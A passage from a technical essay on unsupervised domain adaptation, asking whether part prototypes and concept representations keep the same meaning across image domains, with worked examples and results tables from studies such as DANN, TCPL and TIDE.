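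This example depends on wings and tails appearing in equal numbers. If each bird showed two wings and one tail, two thirds of the source patches would be at A, but only one third of the target patches. A domain classifier could then guess "photograph" at A and "drawing" at B and be wrong only a third of the time, for an estimated distance of about 0.67. DANN's training would discourage this swap. But many parts do occur in equal numbers, since a typical bird has one beak, one tail and one head.

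### The same problem for whole classes

Researchers have studied the corresponding problem for class labels in detail. *Information-Theoretical Learning of Discriminative Clusters for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2012) warned that making the overall distributions of two domains similar does not directly affect how labels depend on the features.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which aligning two domains makes it impossible for one classifier to be accurate in both. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. Before alignment, the rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is correct for every input in both domains. The alignment adds 1 to every source input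 and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, but the source label is 1 in the upper half and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any rule based on the aligned number is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

From this they derive an upper bound on the target error of a classifier h:

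$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\right\}$$

ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, d(S,T) is a distance between the two feature distributions, and f_S and f_T are the correct labelling rules in each domain. Adversarial training works on the first two terms. The last one measures how far the two labelling rules disagree, and in the example it is 1 after alignment. Estimating it requires target labels, which unsupervised adaptation does not have.

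Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the sum of the two domains' error rates when class shares differ between the domains. Suppose half of the source images show flowers and half show sinks, while 90% of the target images show flowers. If the features are perfectly aligned, their bound implies that the error rates add up to at least about 7%. A direct count raises this minimum to 40%, because a classifier with identical feature distributions must predict "flower" equally often in both domains, although the true shares differ by 40 points. When the class shares are equal, the lower bound is zero, so it doesn't rule out large errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is the case in their own example, where the error rates add up to 100%.

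They also trained DANN on three sets of digit images in which the digits are not equally common. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose quickly and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept improving. Too much alignment can therefore lower target accuracy in practice too, though the experiment cannot show that unequal class shares were the only cause.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, study features whose relation to the label reverses between domains, which they call label-flipping features. They prove that matching the overall feature distributions, as DANN does, can pair each class in the source with a different class in the target. One of their experiments uses artificial data with 18 input features, six of which reverse. There are 11 labelled source domains, but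 the first two methods in this table use only one of them:

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 97.9% | 58.9% |
| Matching the feature distributions | 93.5% | 34.5% |
| Using only features that relate to the label in the same way in all 11 source domains | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| Matching the distributions together with those stable features | 88.8% | 85.4% |

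Matching the distributions made the classifier worse than guessing between the two classes. The last method avoids this by using the stable features in place of the missing target labels, so a reversed feature no longer fits. Matching also worked much better with one pool of all 11 source domains, which reached 82.0% in the target domain, than with a single source domain.

Wu and colleagues designed these data to cause the failure. A reversed feature isn't always so harmful. In another experiment, they rotated handwritten digits and added a white bar whose relation to the label reversed in the target domain. Matching the distributions still improved target accuracy from 87.8% to 91.0%, and the method with stable features reached 93.5%.

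Comparing the adapted model with a classifier that uses only stable features can also reveal a failure without target labels. If class proportions are the same in both domains, their rate of disagreement changes between domains by as much as the adapted model's error does, to within twice the stable classifier's source error. Suppose the two disagree on 8% of source images and 60% of target images, and the stable classifier is wrong on 5% of source images. The adapted model's error must then be at least 52 − 10 = 42 percentage points higher in the target. If the stable classifier is weak, the margin is too wide to be useful, as Wu and colleagues found on the artificial data.

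### Conditions under which alignment works

Alignment works under certain conditions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines the central one, generalized label shift. It holds if the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, even if class frequencies differ between them. The source and target errors of any classifier on those features then add up to at most twice its error rate on its worst source class.

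Training can't enforce this condition directly, because it would need target labels. But Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that two other conditions are together sufficient. The first is that the distributions match after the source images are weighted to give both domains the same class shares. In the example of flowers and sinks above, each source flower would count 1.8 times and each source sink 0.2 times. The second is that the feature space divides into one region per class, with each class's images falling into the same region in both domains. This second condition rules out swapped classes, but nobody can confirm it from unlabelled target images.

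Other work replaces this assumption with ones that may be easier to justify. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) states that the right classes typically pair up when the source and target features of each class are "sufficiently near" each other. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) gives related conditions and reports that they hold on VisDA, a dataset of renderings and real images. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that there are enough different source domains and that domains differ in only a few dimensions.

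All of these conditions concern classes, and meeting them does not ensure that a prototype keeps matching the same part. The birds with swapped wings and tails satisfy generalized label shift perfectly. Every bird of the species has one patch at A and one at B in both domains, so a classifier that ignores where the patches lie in the image receives the same features in both. It therefore labels drawings as well as photographs, even though its wing prototype matches tails in the drawings.

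For part prototypes to keep their meaning, wing patches would also have to fall into one region of feature space and tail patches into another, and these regions would have to be the same in both domains. DANN's training has no term that distinguishes the parts of a single class, so whether a drawn wing lands near a photographed one depends largely on what the backbone had already learned and on features such as colour and texture that happen to survive the change of domain.

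## Does closeness in feature space show that a concept has transferred?

Papers on transfer often report that the source and target vectors for a class or concept lie close together, and conclude that the model has learned something both domains share. The swapped wings and tails already show that two different parts can lie at the same point. A more basic problem is that vectors for unrelated things can also be highly similar, so a high similarity may mean very little.

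### How a common offset inflates similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, almost all of which comes from the 10 they share. If every vector from a network starts with a value near 10, that value doesn't help distinguish them. Subtracting the mean of the two vectors, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

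Subtracting the mean of two different vectors from each one makes them opposites, so a real test has to use the mean over many classes. The effect is just as strong with many classes. If a shared component makes up 80% of every vector's squared length and the rest is unrelated, any two vectors have a cosine of about 0.8.

ProtoPNet's squared distance doesn't have this problem, since it is 4 for the two vectors above both before and after centring. But a squared distance of 4 also means little until we know how far apart different parts usually are. The offset does affect the inner product in Huang and colleagues' improved model. That inner product is 99 for this pair and 101 for either vector with itself.

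*Visual Distribution Anchoring for Efficient Prompt Tuning* gives an example with real features. They come from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which turns both into vectors in the same space. The researchers fitted a linear map from the names of classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to the average vector of 16 images per class. For ImageNet classes left out of the fitting, the predicted averages had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.93 with the true ones. They then predicted class averages for five other datasets, which cover textures, satellite images, human actions, aircraft and cars:

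| Predicted against true target averages | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.814 |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting the mean | 0.387 |
| Nearest true average belongs to the right class | 17.8% |
| Rank correlation of the similarities between classes | 0.488 |

Despite the score of 0.814, the predicted average was nearest to the correct class less than 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Classification with the predicted averages reached 49.49%, slightly below the original text-based classifier's 49.91%. True averages from 16 labelled target images per class reached 66.16%, so the predictions missed much of the useful information in the target averages.

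The aircraft images show why a cosine needs a baseline. Images that the method misclassified had an average cosine of 0.960 with their true class, but random pairs of different classes had 0.861. After centring, the figures were 0.653 and 0.003. The 0.653 reflected a real relationship, because the wrong class came from the right manufacturer 38.4% of the time, against 7.98% by chance. But these images were still misclassified, so even a fairly high centred cosine can indicate a similar aircraft rather than the same one.

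All of these vectors are class-mean prototypes, so they describe whole images and give no direct evidence about parts. But the same check would work for part prototypes. A study that reports a cosine of 0.9 between rendered and photographed wheels should also report the cosine between rendered wheels and photographed seats, with both cosines computed after centring.

### Training concepts to be close

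*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) makes closeness a training goal. One network turns an image into a short list of numbers, one per concept, and a second network gives each concept a relevance score. The class prediction depends on the concepts weighted by relevance, together with a second prediction from the concepts alone. The main experiments use as many concepts as classes, so an Office-Home image becomes 65 numbers. The concepts have no names, and their values are not tied to locations in the image. Users see the training images that activate a concept most strongly and have to work out what those images have in common.

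Sinha and colleagues use "concept-shift" to describe when a model learns "significantly divergent concept representations for similar samples across domains". This defines the problem by the distance between vectors, so any method that brings the vectors together counts as removing concept shift, even if a concept responds to wheels in one domain and to the road in the other.

To bring them together, the method keeps an anchor for each class c:

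$$C_c = \frac{\mu}{|S^s_c|}\sum_{x\in S^s_c}F(x) + \frac{1-\mu}{|S^t_c|}\sum_{x\in S^t_c}F(x)$$

F(x) is the list of concept values for image x. S^s_c and S^t_c are small samples of class c from the source and the target, and μ sets the weight of the source. Sinha and colleagues call the anchor a prototype, but it is a kind of class-mean prototype because it averages whole images. They use five source images and one target image per class. This requires some target labels, and their setting provides three labelled target images per class, so the results are not directly comparable with those of unsupervised adaptation.

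A grounding loss then penalizes the mean squared difference between an image's concept values and the anchor of its class. Suppose the source average is (0.9, 0.1), the target average is (0.5, 0.5), and μ, the weight on the source average, is 0.75. The anchor is then (0.8, 0.2). For a target image with concept values (0.5, 0.5), the mean squared difference is 0.09, and training pulls those values towards the source values.

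A contrastive loss is meant to remove "domain noise" from the concepts:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \log\left(\sum_{e^-} e^{\,s(e,\,e^-)/\tau}\right) - \frac{s(e,\,e^+)}{\tau}$$

The function s measures similarity between the concepts of an image, e, and either those of an altered copy of it, e⁺, or those of altered copies of other images, e⁻. With τ set to 0.5, raising the similarity to the altered copy from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As with PIP-Net, the matching pair always comes from one image, so this loss never links a drawn clock to a photographed one. Only the anchor links them, and it does so only for the class as a whole.

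### What the fidelity score measures

Sinha and colleagues evaluate the concepts with a fidelity score. For two images of the same class, it divides the number of concepts they share by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{|C^{x_i}\cap C^{x_j}|}{|C^{x_i}\cup C^{x_j}|}$$

If one image has concepts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other has 2, 3, 4 and 5, the score is 3/5. The formula does not specify how strongly a concept must respond to be counted.

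The closest competitor is BotCL, which is also trained to assign similar concepts to images of the same class. The next table compares the two by target domain, with accuracy averaged over the source domains tested. The published fidelity table probably has its two dataset headings swapped, because it lists Office-Home's art domain under DomainNet and DomainNet's sketch domain under Office-Home.

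| Target domain | Fidelity: BotCL | Fidelity: Sinha and colleagues | Accuracy: BotCL | Accuracy: Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 27.5% | 88.0% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 13.0% | 21.5% |
| VisDA, renderings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| VisDA, real images | 0.83 | 0.81 | 49.8% | 53.4% |
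| Office-Home, art | 0.49 | 0.47 | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 0.55 | 0.55 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| Office-Home, products | 0.51 | 0.52 | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Office-Home, real world | 0.58 | 0.59 | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 0.73 | 0.71 | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| DomainNet, paintings | 0.66 | 0.68 | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| DomainNet, real images | 0.61 | 0.63 | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 0.64 | 0.64 | 51.4% | 53.6% |

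Sinha and colleagues write that their method has higher fidelity than BotCL in most settings. Its fidelity is higher in six of these thirteen domains, equal in four and lower in three, and the difference is never more than 0.02. Their method is more accurate than BotCL in all thirteen, including the three where its fidelity is lower.

In the digit experiments, the fidelity score is a poor measure of transfer. With MNIST as the target, the two models have nearly the same fidelity, but one classifies 88% of the digits correctly and the other 27.5%. On house numbers, both reach a fidelity of 0.89, but each classifies less than a quarter of the digits correctly. A likely reason is that some concepts respond to nearly every image. If nine of ten concepts respond to all digits, any two images score at least 0.9, even if they show different digits. These shared concepts act like the common offset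 in the cosine example. Comparing the score with the score for image pairs from different classes would show whether this is happening.

The score also measures agreement only among images within a target domain, not between the two domains. If every sink in the product pictures activates concept 3 and every clip-art sink activates concept 7, fidelity is perfect in both domains even though the two sets of sinks share no concept.

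Low fidelity is more informative than high fidelity. If two clip-art bicycles share few concepts, the model probably has no stable set of concepts for bicycle parts, unless the pictures show different parts. High fidelity doesn't show that the model has such a set, because a shared concept could come from the wheels, the whole outline or a plain background. The published examples are ambiguous too. Among concepts picked at random from the model for renderings and photographs, one groups aeroplanes with "oddly shaped cars", which Sinha and colleagues describe as samples with wings. In the model for Office-Home's art and real-world images, one concept groups alarm clocks with rotary telephones, apparently because both have round faces. These groups look sensible, but a viewer has to guess the shared property from a few images.

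### When vectors are too close

Sinha and colleagues also varied the strength of the grounding loss on Office-Home and recorded how far the target images ended up from their anchors. Averaged over all 12 pairs of domains, their results were:

| Weight of the grounding loss | Distance to the anchor | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 1.8 | 66.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.32 | 67.4% |
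| 1 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 64.6% |

Closeness in feature space is not a reliable sign that a concept has transferred. Some anchoring helped, but with the strongest anchoring, the vectors were almost identical and accuracy was lower than with no anchoring in 11 of the 12 pairs.

### Matching clusters in foundation-model features

A more direct test is to label target images by closeness and check the labels. Kangin and Angelov (2024), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation within Deep Foundation Latent Spaces*, did this using the frozen features of large pretrained networks. They used the full DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six domains, and sorted each domain's images separately into 1,725 clusters, an average of five per class. They gave each source cluster the label of the real image nearest its centre, and each target cluster the label of the nearest source cluster. A new target image gets the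 label of the nearest target example.

The method's results depended heavily on the network. With features from a ResNet-152, it did substantially worse than MCD, an adversarial adaptation method. With features from SWAG ViT-H/14, a much larger vision transformer, it did better than MCD, and further training the transformer on ImageNet improved nearly every transfer. DINOv2 is generally the stronger network, but it did not do better than SWAG here. So closeness in feature space can carry class labels across domains without adapting the features, but features that work well on other tasks don't necessarily allow this. MCD used a ResNet-101, so it may have done worse than the method with SWAG because of its older backbone, not its training method.

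The errors show that images could be close in these features because they looked alike. The method labelled a photographed diamond as a similar-looking blueberry, and a rough drawing of a bat as an apple, which Kangin and Angelov admit it resembles. It also confused octagons with hexagons, which they attribute to texture outweighing meaning. Every target cluster receives a label, however far away the nearest source cluster is, so a match alone is not evidence of a shared concept. Because the examples are whole images, even a correct "aircraft carrier" label doesn't show whether the deck or the sea made the two pictures similar.

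### Close vectors with different concepts

Concept bottleneck models let researchers inspect the concepts directly. Such a model first scores an image on a list of concepts, such as "black crown" or "yellow belly", and then predicts the class from those scores.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, ran three of these models on clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs, with every component frozen. They used ten kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and missing pixels. At the harshest level, averaged over the ten, they found:

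| | ImageNet | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between clean and corrupted CLIP vectors | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Images whose top concept changed | 82–91% | 89–100% |
| Overlap of the top five concepts (1 = identical) | 0.08–0.16 | 0.00–0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 70–75% | 75–78% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27–35% | 16–29% |

An overlap of 0.16 corresponds to fewer than two shared concepts out of five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the direction of the image vector but reorders the concepts. The reordering is well supported, but the claim about direction is less certain because they report an uncentred cosine. In the aircraft example, which used the same version of CLIP, averages of unrelated classes had a cosine of 0.861. Single images vary more than averages, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the image vector could have changed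 a lot despite a cosine of 0.72.

Small changes in score can also matter a lot when thousands of concepts have nearly equal scores. In one model, the score of the top concept for a photograph of a cockatoo fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058 when random pixels were missing. The classifier divides each score by its usual spread, about 0.00003 for this concept, so its input fell from 4.4 to 1.6 and its prediction changed to American egret. Some changes among the top concepts may be swaps between near-synonyms, since the lists for ImageNet have 2,048 to 4,589 concepts. Zhang and colleagues compare the scores before and after corruption, but they don't compare them with labels of what the image shows.

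In the model that builds its concepts from crops of training images, the most stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the least stable were small, thin, low-resolution crops. Parts such as wheels and beaks usually appear in small crops, so concepts for parts may be less stable. Retraining the last layer on the more stable concepts raised accuracy on moderately corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds.

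### Meaningless concepts can be accurate and close

Good class accuracy does not imply good concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add a concept layer to a frozen backbone and shows that they can reach competitive accuracy even with random concepts.

For example, suppose the backbone describes a bird by two numbers, x = 3 and y = 1. Someone calls 2x − y "yellow belly" and x + y "black crown", which gives scores of 5 and 4. The names are meaningless, but the last layer can still recover x and y from the scores and make the same decision as before. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the features vary in only m directions and the original classifier is linear, m random concepts are enough to recover its predictions exactly.

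A large enough set of random projections also approximately preserves the distances between images. If a backbone puts photographed and drawn sparrows close together, they will be close in the space of random concepts too. A model can therefore have high accuracy and similar concept vectors across domains even if its concept names are meaningless.

Closeness is still useful as a warning. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt the bound behind DANN to concepts learned on one dataset and applied to another, replacing class errors with concept errors. If a classifier can easily tell the two datasets apart, we should expect more concept errors on the new data.

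A small distance between the datasets is evidence that a concept has transferred only if a single rule also works well on both. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that such a rule exists because the definition of a concept stays the same. This is reasonable for images, because a picture of a wing shows a wing in either domain, but the concept layer receives features instead of images. In the example of the swapped wings and tails, the same point in feature space stands for a wing in photographs and a tail in drawings, so the distance is zero but no single rule works for both.

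### Checking concepts against labels in the target

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) test named concepts directly in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They train a model on source images with class and concept labels and on unlabelled target images, then score its concepts against labels in the target. In their bird data, the source images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the target images swap the backgrounds. For their digit data, which includes the MNIST variant MNIST-M, the concepts are 11 shapes, such as ring, line and arc.

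Concept predictions are scored by accuracy and by F1, which combines the share of predicted concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the model finds. F1 matters because most concepts are absent from most images. If a concept appears in 5% of images, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. In one test on skin photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model had 94.1% concept accuracy but an F1 of only 52.2.

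| Transfer | Model | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 2 classes | Ordinary bottleneck | 93.6 | 83.9 | 74.8 |
| | Adaptation model with an added concept layer | 85.4 | 71.9 | 66.8 |
| | Xu and colleagues | 94.6 | 85.0 | 92.9 |
| Birds, 200 classes | Ordinary bottleneck | 93.5 | 83.1 | 63.9 |
| | Adaptation model with an added concept layer | 88.2 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
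| | Xu and colleagues | 95.2 | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | Ordinary bottleneck | 86.3 | 72.9 | 49.7 |
| | Xu and colleagues | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.2 |
| SVHN to MNIST | Ordinary bottleneck | 89.6 | 79.5 | 65.0 |
| | Xu and colleagues | 95.2 | 91.0 | 82.5 |

On digits, concept and class predictions improved together, probably because the digit largely determines which shapes appear. On birds, with two classes, Xu and colleagues raised class accuracy by 18 points over the ordinary bottleneck but concept F1 by only about one point. Their classifier uses a learned vector for each concept, which can carry more information than whether the concept is present, so class accuracy can rise without better concept predictions.

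The model with an added concept layer shows the opposite. On 200 classes, its class accuracy was within half a point of the ordinary bottleneck's, but its concept F1 was nine points lower. The two models differ in more than alignment, so the comparison can't establish that alignment caused the lower F1. The proper control would be the same adaptation model without alignment.

Xu and colleagues argue that perfect alignment is the wrong goal when concepts differ in frequency. If 19% of source birds but only 17% of target birds are mainly brown, a model that predicts "brown" equally often in both domains must make errors in at least one. They therefore cap the reward for confusing the domain classifier. An ideal classifier that can only guess has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so a cap of 0.5 removes the reward for raising the loss before it reaches that level. However, the cap was 0.7 in five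 of their nine transfers. Because this is above the guessing loss, it should rarely have any effect, so relaxed alignment probably doesn't explain the gains there.

Many studies can't make this comparison because their target data have no concept labels. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) adapts a concept bottleneck using only unlabelled target data. When Xu and colleagues ran that method on their bird data, class accuracy was 70.2% with two classes but 0.8% with 200. They could not score its concepts, so it is unclear whether the concepts themselves had failed.

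Concept labels are much better evidence than closeness, but they describe the whole image. A model can correctly report a yellow belly because it recognized the black crown of a species that has both. Checking whether it used the belly would require images with the parts marked, as in the test for part retention. The shifts in Xu and colleagues' study are also mainly in backgrounds and other features unrelated to the label, so good concept scores there don't show that "yellow belly" would transfer from photographs to pencil drawings.

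## Can a model be trained so that its concepts mean the same in both domains?

Sinha and colleagues and Xu and colleagues align concepts that describe whole images. Two other methods train concepts that point to a region of the image and are meant to transfer to a new domain. Gao and colleagues train part prototypes on labelled source images and pseudo-labelled target images together. Agarwal and colleagues train on a single source domain but add maps that mark where the parts lie. Both methods raise accuracy in the target domain, but neither paper reports how often a concept falls on the right part in target images.

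### TCPL: prototypes trained on both domains

Gao and colleagues call their method Transferable Conceptual Prototype Learning (TCPL). Its backbone, a ResNet-50, produces a grid of feature vectors. Max-pooling with windows of several sizes then adds more grids, in which each vector summarizes a larger region. The model takes the inner product of each prototype, a unit vector, with every vector in every grid and keeps the highest value, so one prototype can match both a wheel that fills half the picture and a wheel that fills a corner.

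Pooling can also make it unclear what a prototype represents, because it takes the largest value of each feature separately. If a wheel patch has the features (4, 0) and the road beside it has (0, 3), the pooled vector is (4, 3). A prototype that matches this vector matches a combination of the wheel and the road.

The training objective has three terms:

$$L = L_c + \lambda_1 L_{cdpd} + \lambda_2 L_{dd}$$

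L_c is the usual classification loss, computed on the source labels and the pseudo-labels. L_dd pushes the weights between a prototype and other classes towards zero, much like the last stage of ProtoPNet. L_cdpd, the cross-domain prototype loss, is the term meant to make prototypes work in both domains:

$$L_{cdpd} = \frac{\exp(\tilde r^{s}+\eta\,\tilde r^{t})}{\exp(r^{s}+\eta\, r^{t})}$$

r^s is the average similarity of source images to prototypes of their own class, and r̃^s is their average similarity to prototypes of other classes. r^t and r̃^t are the same quantities for pseudo-labelled target images, and η is the weight on the target terms, which Gao and colleagues set to 1. If the own-class similarities are 0.8 in the source and 0.6 in the target, and the other-class similarities are 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is exp(−0.7), or about 0.50. Raising the target's own-class similarity to 0.8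 lowers the loss to about 0.41.

The published formula appears to contain a slip. It defines r^s using the minimum cosine similarity between any patch of an image and any prototype of its class, but the stated aim is for every image to have some patch close to at least one prototype of its class, which requires the maximum. The minimum may be left over from ProtoPNet's losses, which take a minimum over distances, where the smallest distance corresponds to the largest similarity.

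The choice between the maximum and the minimum similarity determines which patch training pulls towards a prototype. Suppose the patches of a photographed motorcycle have these similarities to a wheel prototype: wheel 0.9, seat 0.3, road 0.1. Training with the maximum pulls the wheel patch closer to the prototype, whereas training with the minimum pulls the road patch closer. The experiments probably used the maximum, but the paper alone isn't enough to confirm this.

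Even the corrected loss does not require a prototype to match the same part in both domains. A model can satisfy it with prototype 1 near a wheel in a rendered motorcycle and near the rider's jacket in a photographed one. Each prototype could also serve only one domain, with all the renderings using prototype 1 and all the photographs using prototype 2.

Projection also treats the domains equally, taking the nearest patch of the class from either one. It first multiplies the similarity of target patches by η, so with η = 1 it picks the nearer patch regardless of domain.

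"Nearest" here means the highest cosine similarity, but the activation map uses the inner product, which also grows with the length of the patch's vector. A patch of length 10 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 4.0, which is higher than the 3.6 scored by a patch of length 4 with a cosine of 0.9. If photographs tend to produce longer vectors than renderings in some regions, that alone can move a peak.

### Three criteria for a pseudo-label

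TCPL's three checks on a pseudo-label use the model's confidence, the predicted label and the best-matching prototype. As described in the text, the prototype check requires more than half of an image's altered copies to have the same best-matching prototype as the original. The printed formula only requires the best-matching prototype to belong to the predicted class. Suppose an image best matches the motorcycle's wheel prototype, while its copies best match the seat, the handlebar and the headlamp. The check described in the text rejects this image, but the formula accepts it. Neither version tests where in the image the match falls, so a prototype that matches the road in every copy passes both.

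### What the accuracy figures say about TCPL

On Office-Home, TCPL averaged 74.32% over the 12 pairs of domains, compared with 73.00% for the best competitor, an earlier self-training method called CST. TCPL was the most accurate method on five of the pairs. On VisDA, it reached 82.1% with a ResNet-50, compared with 80.6% for CST. The full DomainNet was much harder, and TCPL averaged 28.37%. Its accuracy between real images and quick doodles was 1.8% in one direction and 14.0% in the other.

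Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on Office-Home again:

| Version | Average accuracy | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the pseudo-label strategy | 70.99% | |
| Confidence check only | 72.77% | +1.78 |
| Prediction check only | 70.03% | −0.96 |
| Prototype check only | 65.11% | −5.88 |
| Confidence and prediction | 71.21% | +0.22 |
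| Confidence and prototype | 70.93% | −0.06 |
| Prediction and prototype | 69.05% | −1.94 |
| All three checks (full TCPL) | 74.32% | +3.33 |
| Full method without multi-scale pooling | 73.58% | +2.59 |
| Full method without the prototype losses | 73.44% | +2.45 |

The last row is the most relevant to the question of meaning. In that version, training no longer adjusts the prototypes, which change only through projection, and a classifier from CST replaces the usual one. This version still beats CST and comes within 0.88 points of the full method, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on learning good prototypes.

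The prototype check does considerable harm when used alone, probably because it measures only whether the model's predictions are consistent. If the model mistakes a bicycle for a motorcycle, most copies of the bicycle will also match motorcycle prototypes, so the wrong label passes the check.

The reason the three checks work so well together is less clear. Gao and colleagues suggest that the prediction and prototype checks filter out wrong labels that pass the confidence check. But adding only one of them to the confidence check lowers accuracy, by 1.56 and 1.84 points respectively, while adding both raises it. The paper doesn't report how many images each combination accepts or what share of them have correct labels, which would help to explain this pattern.

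### "Consistent in different domains"

Gao and colleagues write that the meanings of a prototype are "consistent in different domains". Their evidence is a figure with example images from VisDA. They name two parts for each of six categories, such as the wheel and seat of a motorcycle, the head and leg of a person, and the fuselage and tail of an aeroplane. The highlighted regions come from images the model trained on.

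The pictures make it plausible that some prototypes match the same part in both domains, but they don't show how many do, because nobody checked the matches against part labels. They also show only some of the evidence behind a decision. In one example, the model classifies a picture of a horse with a total score of 38.6. The three prototypes shown contribute 12.0 of this, including 4.09 from a match on the leg and 4.06 from one on the belly. More than two thirds of the score comes from prototypes that aren't shown.

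The ablations can't fill this gap because they all report class accuracy. For example, Gao and colleagues say that multi-scale pooling keeps a prototype's meaning consistent across sizes, but their experiment shows only that removing it lowers accuracy by 0.74 points. A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could mark the parts in 30 renderings and 30 photographs for each of VisDA's 12 categories, 720 images in total, and then compare part retention with and without the cross-domain loss.

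Gao and colleagues list one limitation that is relevant to what prototypes mean. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes of its own, so motorcycles, trucks and skateboards each need a separate wheel prototype, and training pushes these prototypes apart even though they represent the same kind of part. They suggest learning prototypes that classes can share.

### TIDE: part maps from a diffusion model

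TIDE, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, uses no target images at all. It needs to know where the parts are in the source images, and no standard dataset for this task provides that, so Agarwal and colleagues generate the maps automatically:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists a few distinctive parts for each class, such as whiskers, eyes and ears for a cat.
2. A diffusion model generates one picture per class from a prompt that names these parts. Its cross-attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the picture, mark where each part lies.
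3. DIFT copies these maps from the generated picture to real images.
4. An ordinary classifier, trained on the source images, decides which parts to keep.

The prompt in the first step tells GPT-3.5 to avoid features that appear in only some domains. A cat's fur, for example, is visible in photographs but often missing from sketches. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) instead computes the difference between the CLIP embeddings of a class's descriptions in two domains, and treats concepts similar to this difference as domain-specific.

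The fourth step uses Grad-CAM, a method that computes a heat map of the regions that raised a given output of a network. For class c and part k in image x, the overlap is

$$O_c^k(x)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min\left(S_x^c(i,j),\,G_x^k(i,j)\right)}{\sum_{i,j}G_x^k(i,j)}$$

S is the classifier's heat map and G is the part map. If the part map is 1 at four positions, and the heat map is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 at those positions, the overlap is 2.0/4 = 0.5. TIDE keeps the parts whose average overlap exceeds a threshold. The list therefore depends on what the classifier used in the source domain. A part that would have been a better clue in sketches is left out if the classifier did not use it in photographs.

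Two losses then use the maps. One of them, the saliency alignment loss, is the squared difference between the model's heat map for a part and the map from DIFT, averaged over the parts. It trains the model to base its prediction of "beak" on the beak.

The contrastive loss works on features. For each part, the model multiplies the feature grid by the part map and sums over all positions, which gives one vector for that part. The loss compares two distances. D₊ is the distance from this vector to the one for the same part in an altered copy of the image, and D₋ is the distance to the vector for a different part in another image:

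$$L_{LCC}=\max\left(0,\ D_{+}-D_{-}+\alpha\right)$$

With the margin α at 1, distances of 0.8 to the copy and 1.5 to the other part give a loss of 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the other part is at least 1 farther away than the copy. Unlike TCPL's loss, this one separates the parts of a class, which DANN does not do in the example of the swapped wings and tails. But as in PIP-Net, the matching pair comes from a single image, so nothing links a photographed eye to a drawn one.

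### What improved TIDE's accuracy?

Agarwal and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on two datasets, PACS and VLCS, training on each domain in turn and testing on the other three in the same dataset. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. VLCS contains photographs in five categories, drawn from four collections that differ mainly in background and viewpoint.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | TIDE |
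|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 49.35% | 71.87% | 80.02% |
| VLCS | 59.06% | 63.71% | 77.08% |
| Office-Home | 53.96% | 57.85% | 74.01% |
| DomainNet (40 classes) | 68.20% | 73.30% | 82.14% |

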